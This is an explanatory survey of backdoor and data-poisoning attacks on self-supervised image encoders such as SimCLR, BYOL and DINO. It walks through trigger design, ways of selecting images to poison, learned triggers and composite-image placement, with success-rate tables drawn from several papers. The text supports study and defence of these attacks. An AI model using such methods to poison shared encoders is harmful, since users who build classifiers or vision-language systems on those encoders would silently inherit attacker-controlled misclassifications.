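# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised and contrastive image encoders

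## How image encoders are trained without labels, and what a backdoor in one is

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. A company or research group trains the encoder once, usually on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and other people build classifiers on its embeddings. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in the encoder. Classifiers built on a backdoored encoder work normally on ordinary images, but they assign images that contain a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose.

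Research on these backdoors began in 2021. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) edited the weights of a trained encoder. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) instead pasted a small patch onto some of the encoder's unlabelled training images.

### One encoder, many classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are expensive because a person has to look at each picture. Self-supervised learning instead trains on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. The task serves only to train an encoder that gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, so that a user needs few labels to tell classes apart.

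The user then only has to run each labelled picture through the encoder and train a small classifier to predict the picture's class from the resulting vector. The encoder usually stays fixed, or "frozen", during this step, so one encoder can serve many tasks.

DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a current example. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about seven billion parameters that outputs embeddings of 4,096 numbers, then trained a family of smaller networks to imitate it. Meta published the weights under a commercial licence. According to Meta's release announcement, *DINOv3* (2025), the World Resources Institute uses the encoder to detect tree loss in satellite images, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses the previous version, DINOv2, to build robots for exploring Mars.

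Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 is another widely used family of encoders, trained on images paired with text (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). *RADIO1D* (2026), a paper on compact image representations, lists Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma among the vision-language models (systems that take images as well as text) that use SigLIP 2 to process images. People also build security tools on shared encoders. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compared 24 frozen encoders as a basis for detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition camera, such as with a photograph or a mask. A flaw in a popular encoder could affect all of these users, none of whom took part in training it.

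### Contrastive training, step by step

Contrastive learning is a kind of self-supervised learning that pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes others apart. SimCLR, a 2020 method, is the clearest example.

Each training step starts with a batch of N images. The training program makes two views of each image, a view being a randomly altered copy: it crops and resizes the picture, perhaps flips it, shifts its colours, turns it grey or blurs it. That gives 2N views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair. The encoder f turns every view into an embedding. A second, much smaller network, the projection head g, turns each embedding into another vector z, and the loss applies to z. For a positive pair of views i and j the loss is

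$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The sum in the denominator runs over all 2N views except i, so it includes the partner j as well as every negative. The temperature τ is a positive constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and behaves like the probability of picking j from the 2N − 1 other views as the one that comes from the same image as i.

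In a batch of two images, for example, view i is compared with three other views. If it is equally similar to all three, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is about 1.10. If training raises the similarity with its partner to 0.9 and leaves the other two at 0.1, then with τ = 0.5 the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. With τ = 0.1, the same similarities give a loss below 0.001.

The program adds up this loss over all positive pairs, adjusts the weights of f and g to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. After training, it discards g and keeps f.

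The formula contains no class labels, so photographs of two different trucks count as a negative pair, just as photographs of a truck and a cat do. Any feature that the two views of an image share and other images lack helps lower the loss, whether it is the outline of a truck or a mark somebody pasted onto the picture.

Other methods change parts of this recipe:

- MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, also uses a contrastive loss, but it draws its negatives from a long queue of recent images, whose vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.
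- BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, has no negative pairs and trains one network to predict what a slowly updated copy of it outputs for the other view of the same image.
- Masked autoencoders, from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, match no views at all: they hide about 75% of an image's patches and train the encoder, with a temporary decoder, to reconstruct the missing pixels.
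- CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that a picture and its own text form the positive pair.

The newer encoders combine these training objectives. DINOv3 uses a loss on whole views and another for reconstructing hidden patches in embedding space, and SigLIP 2 adds self-supervised losses to training on image-text pairs.

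### From embeddings to classes

The simplest classifier a user can build is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. For an image x with embedding f(x), the layer computes a score w_c · f(x) + b_c for each class c, where w_c is a learned weight vector and b_c is a learned constant, and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers also use linear probes to evaluate encoders. Grill and colleagues report that a linear probe on a BYOL encoder classified 74.3% of test images correctly on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes. Some users train a slightly deeper network on the embeddings, as Jia and colleagues did in most of their experiments, and some continue training the encoder itself.

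An encoder trained on image-text pairs also allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled pictures. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier then assigns a new picture to the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. Accuracy depends heavily on the task. In Jia and colleagues' tests, zero-shot CLIP reached 94.6% accuracy on STL10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and 11.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from Google Street View. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

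### What changes when the attacker has no labels

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it, and its target class is the class the attacker wants pictures with the trigger to receive. A trigger can be as plain as a white square in the corner of the picture, or it can be a change to the picture's frequencies too faint for a viewer to notice.

In an ordinary supervised backdoor attack, the attacker can falsify labels. BadNets, an early attack of this kind, pastes the trigger onto training pictures of various things and changes their labels to the target class, such as "stop sign". The classifier then learns to link the trigger directly to that label through the usual classification loss.

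Self-supervised training uses no labels, so an attacker has none to falsify. The user supplies the labels later, and they are correct. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacker's influence on the classes as indirect, exerted only through the embeddings. This is enough because the user's classifier receives only the embedding. If a triggered picture of a cat and a clean picture of a truck had identical embeddings, any classifier on that encoder would give them the same class. Real attacks bring the embeddings close together without making them identical, so they depend on the user having a class for trucks and on the classifier putting both embeddings on the same side of its boundary.

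Li and colleagues point out that a supervised backdoor, unlike a backdoor in an encoder, need not bring triggered pictures and target-class pictures together in embedding space, because the classifier can learn to map two separate groups of embeddings to the same label. This is one reason a defence designed for supervised backdoors may fail on an encoder.

### Two kinds of access

A data-poisoning attack inserts the backdoor through altered training images. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes altered pictures on the web and waits for someone's data-collection script to download them. This attacker has no control over training and needs no information about the encoder's architecture, optimiser or settings. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks this information and also does not know what classifier the user will train or whether the user will retrain the encoder.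 The attacker needs some pictures of the target class to alter, and cannot be sure which of them will end up in the training set.

Poisoned images could enter a training set like DINOv3's through public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from such posts, all of which had passed the platform's moderation for harmful content. They grouped the images automatically using DINOv2 embeddings and sampled evenly across the groups to select 1,689 million. They also added images from the same pool that resembled those in selected datasets, along with several public datasets in raw form. The collection is too large for people to inspect in full, which helps an attacker. But the main selection kept only about one image in ten, and an attacker might need to get millions of images through it. Saha and colleagues altered 0.5% of their training images, which would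 be more than eight million of the 1,689 million, though an attack at that scale might not need the same share.

A weight-editing attack starts from a finished encoder. Jia and colleagues consider two possible attackers: the provider who trained the encoder, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, trains it further to implant the backdoor, and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Both have full control over the encoder's weights. Both also have a shadow dataset, which is a set of unlabelled pictures used during the editing, and at least one reference image, which is an example of the target class and can come from a web search. The provider can use the encoder's original training data as the shadow dataset, and a third party can use other pictures. The attacker must then persuade people to use the altered copy, so the attack applies only to users who take their encoder from an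 untrusted source, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

Neither attacker tampers with the user's labelled data or the training of the user's classifier, so a user could check every label by hand, train the classifier on a trusted machine, and still have a backdoored classifier.

### How researchers measure success

A downstream classifier is one that a user trains on the encoder's embeddings. Its clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that it classifies correctly. If clean accuracy is much lower with the backdoored encoder than with the original, users may notice that something is wrong, so a good attack leaves it almost unchanged.

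Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Saha and colleagues use a variant, counting false positives, which are test images from other classes that the classifier puts in the target class. In experiments where the encoder's training images and the user's task have different classes, Li and colleagues instead measure how far accuracy drops on triggered images, whichever wrong class the classifier picks.

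An attack success rate means little without a baseline, which is the same measurement on a classifier built on an unattacked encoder. The baseline is rarely zero. Jia and colleagues add the trigger to all the test images, including those already in the target class, so correct classifications of those images count as successes. Their baseline was 10.4% on STL10, which has ten equally common classes, and 2.8% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes.

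On SVHN, 37.5% of the triggered digits were classified as the target class, "one", before anybody had attacked the encoder. After the attack the figure was 99.1%, so the backdoor accounts for about 62 of those percentage points. Jia and colleagues attribute the high baseline to "one" being the most common digit in the dataset, but that is probably only part of the reason. With the same dataset and target class, and therefore the same digit frequencies, the baseline was 46.1% on an encoder trained on STL10 and 20.8% on CLIP's encoder. The trigger also covered about a tenth of the picture in the first case and a twentieth in the second. A weak classifier may well default to the most common class when part of the digit is covered, so researchers have to measure the baseline again for each encoder and trigger.

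The zero-shot test on SVHN is more extreme. The target class was "zero", and the classifier already assigned 53.6% of triggered images to that class with the unattacked CLIP encoder. The attack raised this to 100%, but the classifier's accuracy on clean digits was below 12%.

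## Adding a trigger to unlabelled images of one class

The simplest way to poison an encoder is to add the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class and leave them where somebody will collect them as training data. If the target class is Rottweilers, the trigger appears only on pictures of Rottweilers during training, and the encoder may learn to associate it with that breed. Later attacks use the same method but change the trigger or how the attacker finds the pictures.

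### A visible patch on half of one class

Researchers now call Saha and colleagues' attack SSL-Backdoor. It has five steps:

1. The attacker picks a target class and a trigger. The triggers are squares of smoothly varying colour, which Saha and colleagues made by enlarging a random 4×4 grid of coloured pixels to 50×50.
2. The attacker pastes the square at a random place on half the target-class images in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. This gives about 650 altered images, a poisoning rate of 0.5%.
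3. The victim, meaning whoever trains the encoder, runs an ordinary self-supervised method on the whole set.
4. A user trains a linear probe on clean, correctly labelled images. In the main experiment the user has labels for 1% of the training set, or about 13 images per class.
5. The attacker pastes the same square onto new pictures, again at random places.

Saha and colleagues ran this attack ten times, each time with a different class and trigger, on six training methods. Three of the methods pull together the embeddings of two views of an image: MoCo v2 (an improved MoCo), BYOL, and MSF, which extends BYOL by also pulling the embedding of one view towards the nearest neighbours of the other. The other three, Jigsaw, RotNet and masked autoencoders, don't match views. Jigsaw trains a network to work out how the pieces of a shuffled image fit together, and RotNet trains it to tell how far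 an image has been rotated.

The results are counts of false positives. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, 50 per class, so 4,950 lie outside any given target class. Dividing the count by 4,950 gives the attack success rate, which is the share of those images that the classifier assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Success rate, clean | Success rate, poisoned |
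|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 0.3% | 29.1% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

All figures are averages over the ten runs, measured on images with the patch. On images without it, the poisoned encoders did as well as the clean ones. With MoCo v2, the poisoned encoders reached 50.1% accuracy and the clean ones 49.9%. With BYOL, the poisoned encoders reached 61.6% and the clean ones 60.0%.

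The difference between the methods fits Saha and colleagues' expectation that the attack depends on matching views. The effect nearly disappeared in a control where only one of the two views could carry the trigger. Jigsaw and RotNet are poor alternatives for avoiding the attack, because their clean accuracy was only about 20%. The masked autoencoder result is harder to interpret. A linear probe on 1% of the labels worked poorly for that encoder, so Saha and colleagues trained the whole network on the labelled images instead, which may have weakened the backdoor.

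Results also varied widely around the averages. With BYOL and "gas mask" as the target class, the patch produced 3,682 false positives, a success rate of 74%. With BYOL and "vacuum cleaner", it produced 289, compared with 126 for a clean encoder. With MSF, it produced 2,520 for "ambulance" but only 14 for "Rottweiler", one fewer than with the clean encoder. Each class had its own trigger and each combination was run only once, so the differences could be due to the class, the trigger or chance. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) suggest that one reason attacks fail is that the picture's content competes with the trigger, so the encoder may still represent a patched panda mostly as a panda.

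### Whether the patch attack stays under 10%

Later papers tend to describe this attack as weaker than the figures above show. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) write that converting the false positives to a success rate gives less than 10%. That is true of the MoCo v2 average with 1% of the labels, and MoCo v2 is their default method. But the success rate is above 10% for BYOL and MSF, and so is the MoCo v2 average with 10% of the labels. Of the 30 individual runs with the three view-matching methods, 17 were above 10%.

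Zhang and colleagues ran the patch attack themselves, with a 40×40 patch and MoCo v2, and measured 5.5% on ImageNet-100 and as little as 1% on a flower-recognition task. Their results were higher on a second set of 100 ImageNet classes, ranging from 8% to 18.3% across four target classes, with three above 10%.

Li and colleagues give an even lower figure, at most 2% on ImageNet-100. Every view-matching method in Saha and colleagues' experiment averaged higher than that. The figure fits a separate run on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but Li and colleagues' own re-run of the attack on ImageNet-100 gave 5.5% to 10.2%. The patch attack is erratic and often weak, but "under 10%" describes its results with one training method, not the attack in general.

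### How many images the patch needs

Saha and colleagues varied the poisoning rate with MoCo v2. When they patched every image of the target class, a rate of 1%, false positives rose to 1,683, or 34% of the images outside the class. The effect shrank as the rate fell, and at 0.05%, or about 65 images, a poisoned encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

On the full ImageNet, they patched all the Rottweiler images, which made up 0.1% of the training set. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, which is only 2% of the 49,950 validation images from other classes, even though they had altered about twice as many images as in the 0.5% runs on ImageNet-100. The number of poisoned images therefore does not determine the outcome by itself.

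Part of the explanation is that the trigger sent many pictures to the wrong breed of dog. The five classes that gained most were Rottweiler, Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke and EntleBucher. In ImageNet-100, each class has fewer similar classes to absorb the misdirected images. An attacker can also target a whole group of classes. When Saha and colleagues patched a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, again 0.1% of the data, the patch sent 1,538 images to "Egyptian cat", 608 to "tabby cat" and 561 to "tiger cat". An attacker who only needs a picture to be classified as some kind of cat would succeed more often than the rate for any single class suggests.

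The attack is much more effective when the trigger appears only on related images. In an untargeted version, Saha and colleagues patched 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, about 6,500 chosen at random from all classes, aiming only to lower accuracy on patched images. Accuracy fell from 46.6% to 41.7%. The targeted attack on MoCo v2 had lowered accuracy by about as much, 4.5 points, with a tenth as many altered images. Most of the untargeted effect came from one of the five triggers, which lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 30.6%, while another had no effect. Saha and colleagues' explanation is that a patch that appears on all kinds of images does not become associated with any particular kind.

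### A faint colour change across the whole picture

A person who looks at the training images can see a patch trigger, and a random crop can cut it off. Li and colleagues designed CTRL (Contrastive Trojan Learning) to avoid both problems.

CTRL hides the trigger in the image's frequencies. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and gives the strength of each. The attacker first separates the image's brightness from its two colour channels, because people notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness. The attacker then transforms the colour channels, adds a fixed amount to the strength of two frequencies (numbers 15 and 31 by default), and converts the result back to an ordinary image, which looks unchanged. The added waves repeat across the entire image, so every crop contains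 some of the trigger.

As before, the attacker adds the trigger to images of the target class and releases them. Li and colleagues also derive, under simplifying assumptions, that making the features of two views of such an image more similar also moves the trigger's features closer to those of the class.

The attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. The training images need a faint trigger because somebody might inspect them, but visibility may matter less to the attacker at test time. By default, Li and colleagues added 50 to the chosen frequencies in training and 100 at test time.

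They compared CTRL with a randomly placed patch at a poisoning rate of 1%, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32×32 photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet-100 shrunk to 64×64. SimSiam, the third training method, resembles BYOL but has no slowly updated copy of the network. The figures are attack success rates.

| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none (clean encoder) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
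| CIFAR-10 | patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | none (clean encoder) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | patch | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | none (clean encoder) | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

CTRL did better than the patch in all nine comparisons, and the gap was widest on CIFAR-100. To check whether cropping hurt the patch, Li and colleagues always placed it in the lower-right corner, where crops often miss it. The patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 then dropped to between 10.5% and 11.2%, about the same as with a clean encoder.

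On ImageNet-100, CTRL misdirected fewer than 40% of images. The encoders were also poor, with a clean accuracy of 40% to 46%. Li and colleagues write in their appendix that they took the 50 labelled images per class for the user's classifier from the test set. For ImageNet-100 that would be the entire test set, so even those accuracies may be too high.

None of these figures matches the abstract, which gives a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the data poisoned. The 99% comes from a separate experiment with SimCLR, in which Li and colleagues raised the trigger's strength from 50 in training to 250 at test time. With the strength kept at 50 for the test, the success rate was 36%, though another table gives 67.3% for what seems to be the same setting.

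A poisoning rate of 1% can also be a large share of the target class. In a balanced dataset of 100 classes, each class makes up 1% of the images, so on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 the attacker altered as many pictures as the target class contains. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered a tenth of the class. Somebody posting pictures on the web could not realistically alter every picture of a truck that a scraper will find. CTRL is much less effective at lower rates. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, its success rate was close to 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and roughly 24% at 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, it was 12% at 0.1%.

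The attack's success rate also depends on the encoder's architecture. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it ranged from 85.3% with ResNet-18, a standard small network, to 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2, a network designed for phones. Adding waves to the colour channels generally means altering the image file, whereas an attacker could print a patch and hold it in front of a camera.

### Finding images of one class without labels

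Both attacks need several hundred images of a single class. A web search can supply them for trucks or cats, but may not for specialised data. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CEM500K, a public collection of 500,000 unlabelled electron-microscope images of cells. In the paper's scenario, the attacker runs an unofficial download site for such a dataset. The attacker has every image and can alter a few before distributing the copy, but lacks the expertise to tell what the images show.

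Wang and colleagues found that adding the trigger to randomly chosen images left the attack's success rate close to chance in most cases, which agrees with Saha and colleagues' untargeted result. The attacker needs a group of similar images, and can find one using an encoder already trained without labels.

Their first method clusters the images' embeddings with K-means and poisons images from the smallest cluster that is big enough, because images in small clusters tend to be more likely to share a class. But K-means starts from random positions, and an unlucky start sometimes produced a cluster in which only about 20% of the images shared a class.

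The second method, contrastive selection, avoids the random start. Suppose the attacker can afford to poison M images. For every image x in the dataset, the attacker finds the M images with the most similar embeddings, called P_x, and the M next most similar, called N_x, and computes

$$s(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x) \cdot f(x^+) \; - \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x) \cdot f(x')$$

where f(x) is the embedding of x. The score is high when x sits in a tight group of about M images with a gap around it. The attacker takes the image with the highest score and adds the trigger to its M nearest neighbours. Given a trained encoder, the selection takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

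On ImageNet-100 the contrastive method picked a group in which 99.7% of the images shared a class, against 94.3% for K-means and 1.7% for random choice. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 90.4%, 86.9% and 10.7%. Wang and colleagues then added a small patch to the chosen images and trained encoders with four methods, including Barlow Twins, another method that matches views. These are the success rates:

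| Dataset | Selection | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 14.9% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | K-means | 98.8% | 44.0% | 47.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 88.2% | 62.1% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | random | 1.2% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | K-means | 40.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | contrastive | 74.5% | 50.4% | 72.4% | 73.9% |

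Contrastive selection also worked against two newer methods on ImageNet-100, with success rates of 55.0% on DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, and 69.8% on MoCo v3.

Labels would have helped this attacker only a little. Wang and colleagues tested this by using the true labels to draw every poisoned image from the class that contrastive selection had found. The attack's success rate against SimCLR was then 75.0% on ImageNet-100, half a point higher than without labels, and 95.3% on CIFAR-10, seven points higher. They describe the gap as under one percentage point, which is true only of ImageNet-100.

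The attacker cannot choose the target class. Wang and colleagues count success for whichever class receives the most triggered images, and the attacker learns which class that is only afterwards. The poisoning rates were also high, at 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet-100, each equal to about 60% of the images in one class. The experiments also used everyday photographs, which encoders separate well by class. The attack succeeds less often when the selected images come from a mix of classes. When Wang and colleagues selected CIFAR-10 images using embeddings from a Barlow Twins encoder, only 65% of the group shared a class, and success against SimCLR fell from 88% to 59%. Groups of cell images might be at least as mixed.

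Surprisingly, Wang and colleagues' patch on 0.6% of ImageNet-100 gave 50% success against MoCo v2, while Saha and colleagues' patch on 0.5% averaged 9%. The two groups used different patches, and Wang and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200 and gave the user more labels. Their selection also favours the class that forms the tightest group, which may be an easier target than a class picked at random.

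### Learning the trigger

An attacker who uses the patch or the CTRL waves is guessing that the trigger will survive training. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BLTO, a method in which the attacker instead simulates the victim's training and adjusts the trigger until it works.

They see two obstacles for a fixed trigger. Cropping, recolouring and blurring can damage it. Contrastive training also pushes different images apart, even when they share the trigger, which makes it harder to link the trigger to the class.

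In BLTO the trigger is the output of a small neural network, the generator g, which takes a picture and returns a slightly altered one. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker also trains a surrogate encoder f as a stand-in for the victim's and looks for the generator weights ψ that solve

$$\max_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\; f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(D \cup g_\psi(x_r);\, \theta\big)$$

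Here x is any clean picture, x_r is a reference image of the target class, t_1 and t_2 are random crops and recolourings, D is a clean dataset, and L is the contrastive training loss. The right-hand condition is that the surrogate has trained on data containing the poisoned reference images. The left-hand side expresses the goal that, for such an encoder, the embedding of any picture with the trigger should be close to those of the target class.

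The attacker cannot solve this exactly, so they alternate between the two parts. First, the surrogate trains on the poisoned data for some steps, as a victim's encoder would. Then the attacker freezes the surrogate and adjusts the generator so that triggered pictures move closer to the reference images. The attacker regularly restarts the surrogate from scratch. After many rounds, the attacker runs the finished generator on the reference images and releases the results. At test time, the attacker can use the same generator to add the trigger to any picture.

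Sun and colleagues used SimSiam for the surrogate and poisoned 1% of the data. The table shows the range of success rates when the victim trained with SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam, alongside the results of Sun and colleagues' re-runs of the two older attacks.

| Dataset | Patch | CTRL | BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13–21% | 24–35% | 85–95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10–42% | 53–86% | 86–92% |
| ImageNet-100 | 6–14% | 36–47% | 96–100% |

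Clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the unattacked encoders' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, when the victim used MoCo, BLTO had a success rate of 81.9%, compared with 26.8% for CTRL and 12.2% for the patch. (The paper prints these figures under the caption of a neighbouring table, apparently by mistake.) BLTO's success rate was 82.7% when the victim trained a vision transformer, a different kind of network from the surrogate, on ImageNet-100.

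Adjusting the generator and training the surrogate on poisoned data both contribute to the attack's success. When the attacker didn't adjust the generator, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 12%. When the attacker adjusted the generator but didn't train the surrogate on poisoned data, the success rate was 72% against SimCLR, 60% against BYOL and 17% against SimSiam.

BLTO's clearest advantage over CTRL appeared when the victim added blur to the training views. Blurring is part of SimCLR's recipe, but Li and colleagues left it out of their CTRL experiments. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, blur cut CTRL's success rate from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance level, because it smooths away the fine waves that make up CTRL's trigger. BLTO's success rate stayed at 99%. Its learned triggers follow the large shapes of the picture, and on one ImageNet image they looked like the tentacles of a nautilus,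 the target class.

These are strong results, but the setting favours the attacker. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues poisoned as many pictures as the target class has in the training set (500 apples and 1,300 nautiluses). By default, the user's classifier was a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than a linear probe. It gave a picture the class of the labelled images with the most similar embeddings, and it could use the whole labelled training set. The attacker's clean data came from the same dataset as the victim's. Sun and colleagues loosened this last condition by mixing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 in the victim's training data. Success stayed above 90%, and reached 99.4% when CIFAR-10 pictures made up only 1% of the mix, which at that poisoning rate means all of them carried the trigger.

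### How far the results repeat

On CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate was 62% to 85% in Li and colleagues' experiments but 24% to 35% in Sun and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to better training of the victim's encoders, which reached 90% clean accuracy in their experiments and about 80% in Li and colleagues'. This explanation does not hold for the other datasets. Sun and colleagues' encoders were more accurate there too, but CTRL's success rate against BYOL on CIFAR-100 was 86%, compared with 42% in Li and colleagues' experiments.

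A third group, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), has since tested the attacks in one common set-up in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, to find out whether a dataset's owner could use such triggers to prove that somebody had trained on the data. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target class and trained ResNet-18 encoders with four methods.

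The patch's success rate ranged from 13% with MoCo v2 to 39% with BYOL. CTRL's was 97.9% with SimCLR, 93.2% with SimSiam, about 66% with BYOL, and 10%, no better than guessing, with MoCo v2. BLTO's stayed between 90.8% and 92.8% with all four training methods. On ImageNet-100, the success rates of the patch and CTRL both fell to near the guessing level, while BLTO's fell by about ten percentage points and fluctuated considerably during training.

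Dai and colleagues thus confirm that BLTO performs best, though somewhat less well on ImageNet-100 than Sun and colleagues measured. The three groups' results for CTRL on ImageNet-100 range from almost zero to 47%. Blur in the victim's training recipe would be enough to cause a near-zero result.

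## Composite images designed around random cropping

To make a composite image, the attacker puts target-class content in one part of the picture and the trigger in another, then relies on the victim's random cropping to separate them. Sometimes one crop shows only part of a truck and the other shows only the trigger. Because both crops come from the same file, training treats them as a positive pair and pulls their embeddings together. A patch or wave pattern added to a target-class picture lies on top of the object instead, so both crops usually show the object. The encoder can then match the crops by the object alone, and may learn only a weak link between the object and the trigger.

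This construction also needs fewer pictures of the target class, since the attacker can paste the same truck into hundreds of different images.

### From one chosen picture to any triggered picture

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) uses composite images in an attack that mostly works without a trigger. The attacker picks one clean image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and wants a downstream classifier to label it "speed limit". They join it to reference images of speed-limit signs in all four arrangements (left, right, above and below). Joined images are common on the web, so these composites need not look suspicious.

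Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 using 50 reference images and ran ten trials per task, each with a different chosen picture. The classifier assigned the picture to the attacker's class in eight trials on STL10, nine on a face-mask task and five on satellite images. On STL10, the average cosine similarity between the chosen picture and the reference images was 0.18 with a clean encoder and 0.69 with a poisoned one.

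The attack also has a backdoor version, which replaces the single chosen picture with many ordinary pictures that carry a trigger. When the attack used 50 reference images of airplanes and 500 pictures from other classes, a downstream classifier labelled 96.5% of triggered STL10 images "airplane". However, the images were only 32×32 pixels, and the 10×10 trigger covered about a tenth of each.

### How CorruptEncoder builds a picture

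CorruptEncoder is the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to work with very few reference images, three by default. The attacker makes each poisoned image as follows:

1. Take one of the reference images and cut out the object, for example a dog, along its outline. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand with a labelling tool.
2. Pick a random background image, in their case from Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and enlarge or crop it to the desired size.
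3. Paste the cut-out at the left, right, top or bottom of the background, choosing the side at random.
4. Paste the trigger, a 40×40 patch of random coloured pixels, into the area that the object leaves free.

The cut-outs matter because the attacker often reuses the same three reference images. If every composite contained a whole reference image, the encoder might link the trigger to the lawn behind the dog. Changing the background each time leaves the dog and the trigger as the only things the composites share.

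### Where to put the object and the trigger

The attacker wants as many crop pairs as possible to separate the object from the trigger. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a geometry problem. Let the object be o_w wide and o_h high, the whole picture (the canvas) b_w wide and b_h high, and the trigger a square of side l. Suppose that training cuts two square crops, V₁ and V₂, both of side s, at random positions. Writing o for the object's area and e for the trigger's, they define two probabilities:

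$$p_1(s) = \Pr\{V_1 \subset o \ \text{and}\ V_1 \cap e = \emptyset\}, \qquad p_2(s) = \Pr\{V_2 \supset e \ \text{and}\ V_2 \cap o = \emptyset\}$$

So p₁ is the chance that the first crop lies entirely inside the object, and p₂ is the chance that the second crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object. The conditions differ because part of a dog is enough to recognise a dog, while the encoder needs to see the complete trigger. The crop size also varies, so they average the product over all sizes from 0 to S, the shorter side of the canvas:

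$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Two theorems give the placement that makes p largest for the layout with the object on the left. The results for the other three layouts follow by symmetry.

According to the first theorem, the object should touch the left edge, and the trigger should sit in the centre of the free rectangle to the object's right. Placing the object at the edge leaves the widest free area. Centring the trigger gives a crop the most room to move while still containing the trigger and avoiding the object.

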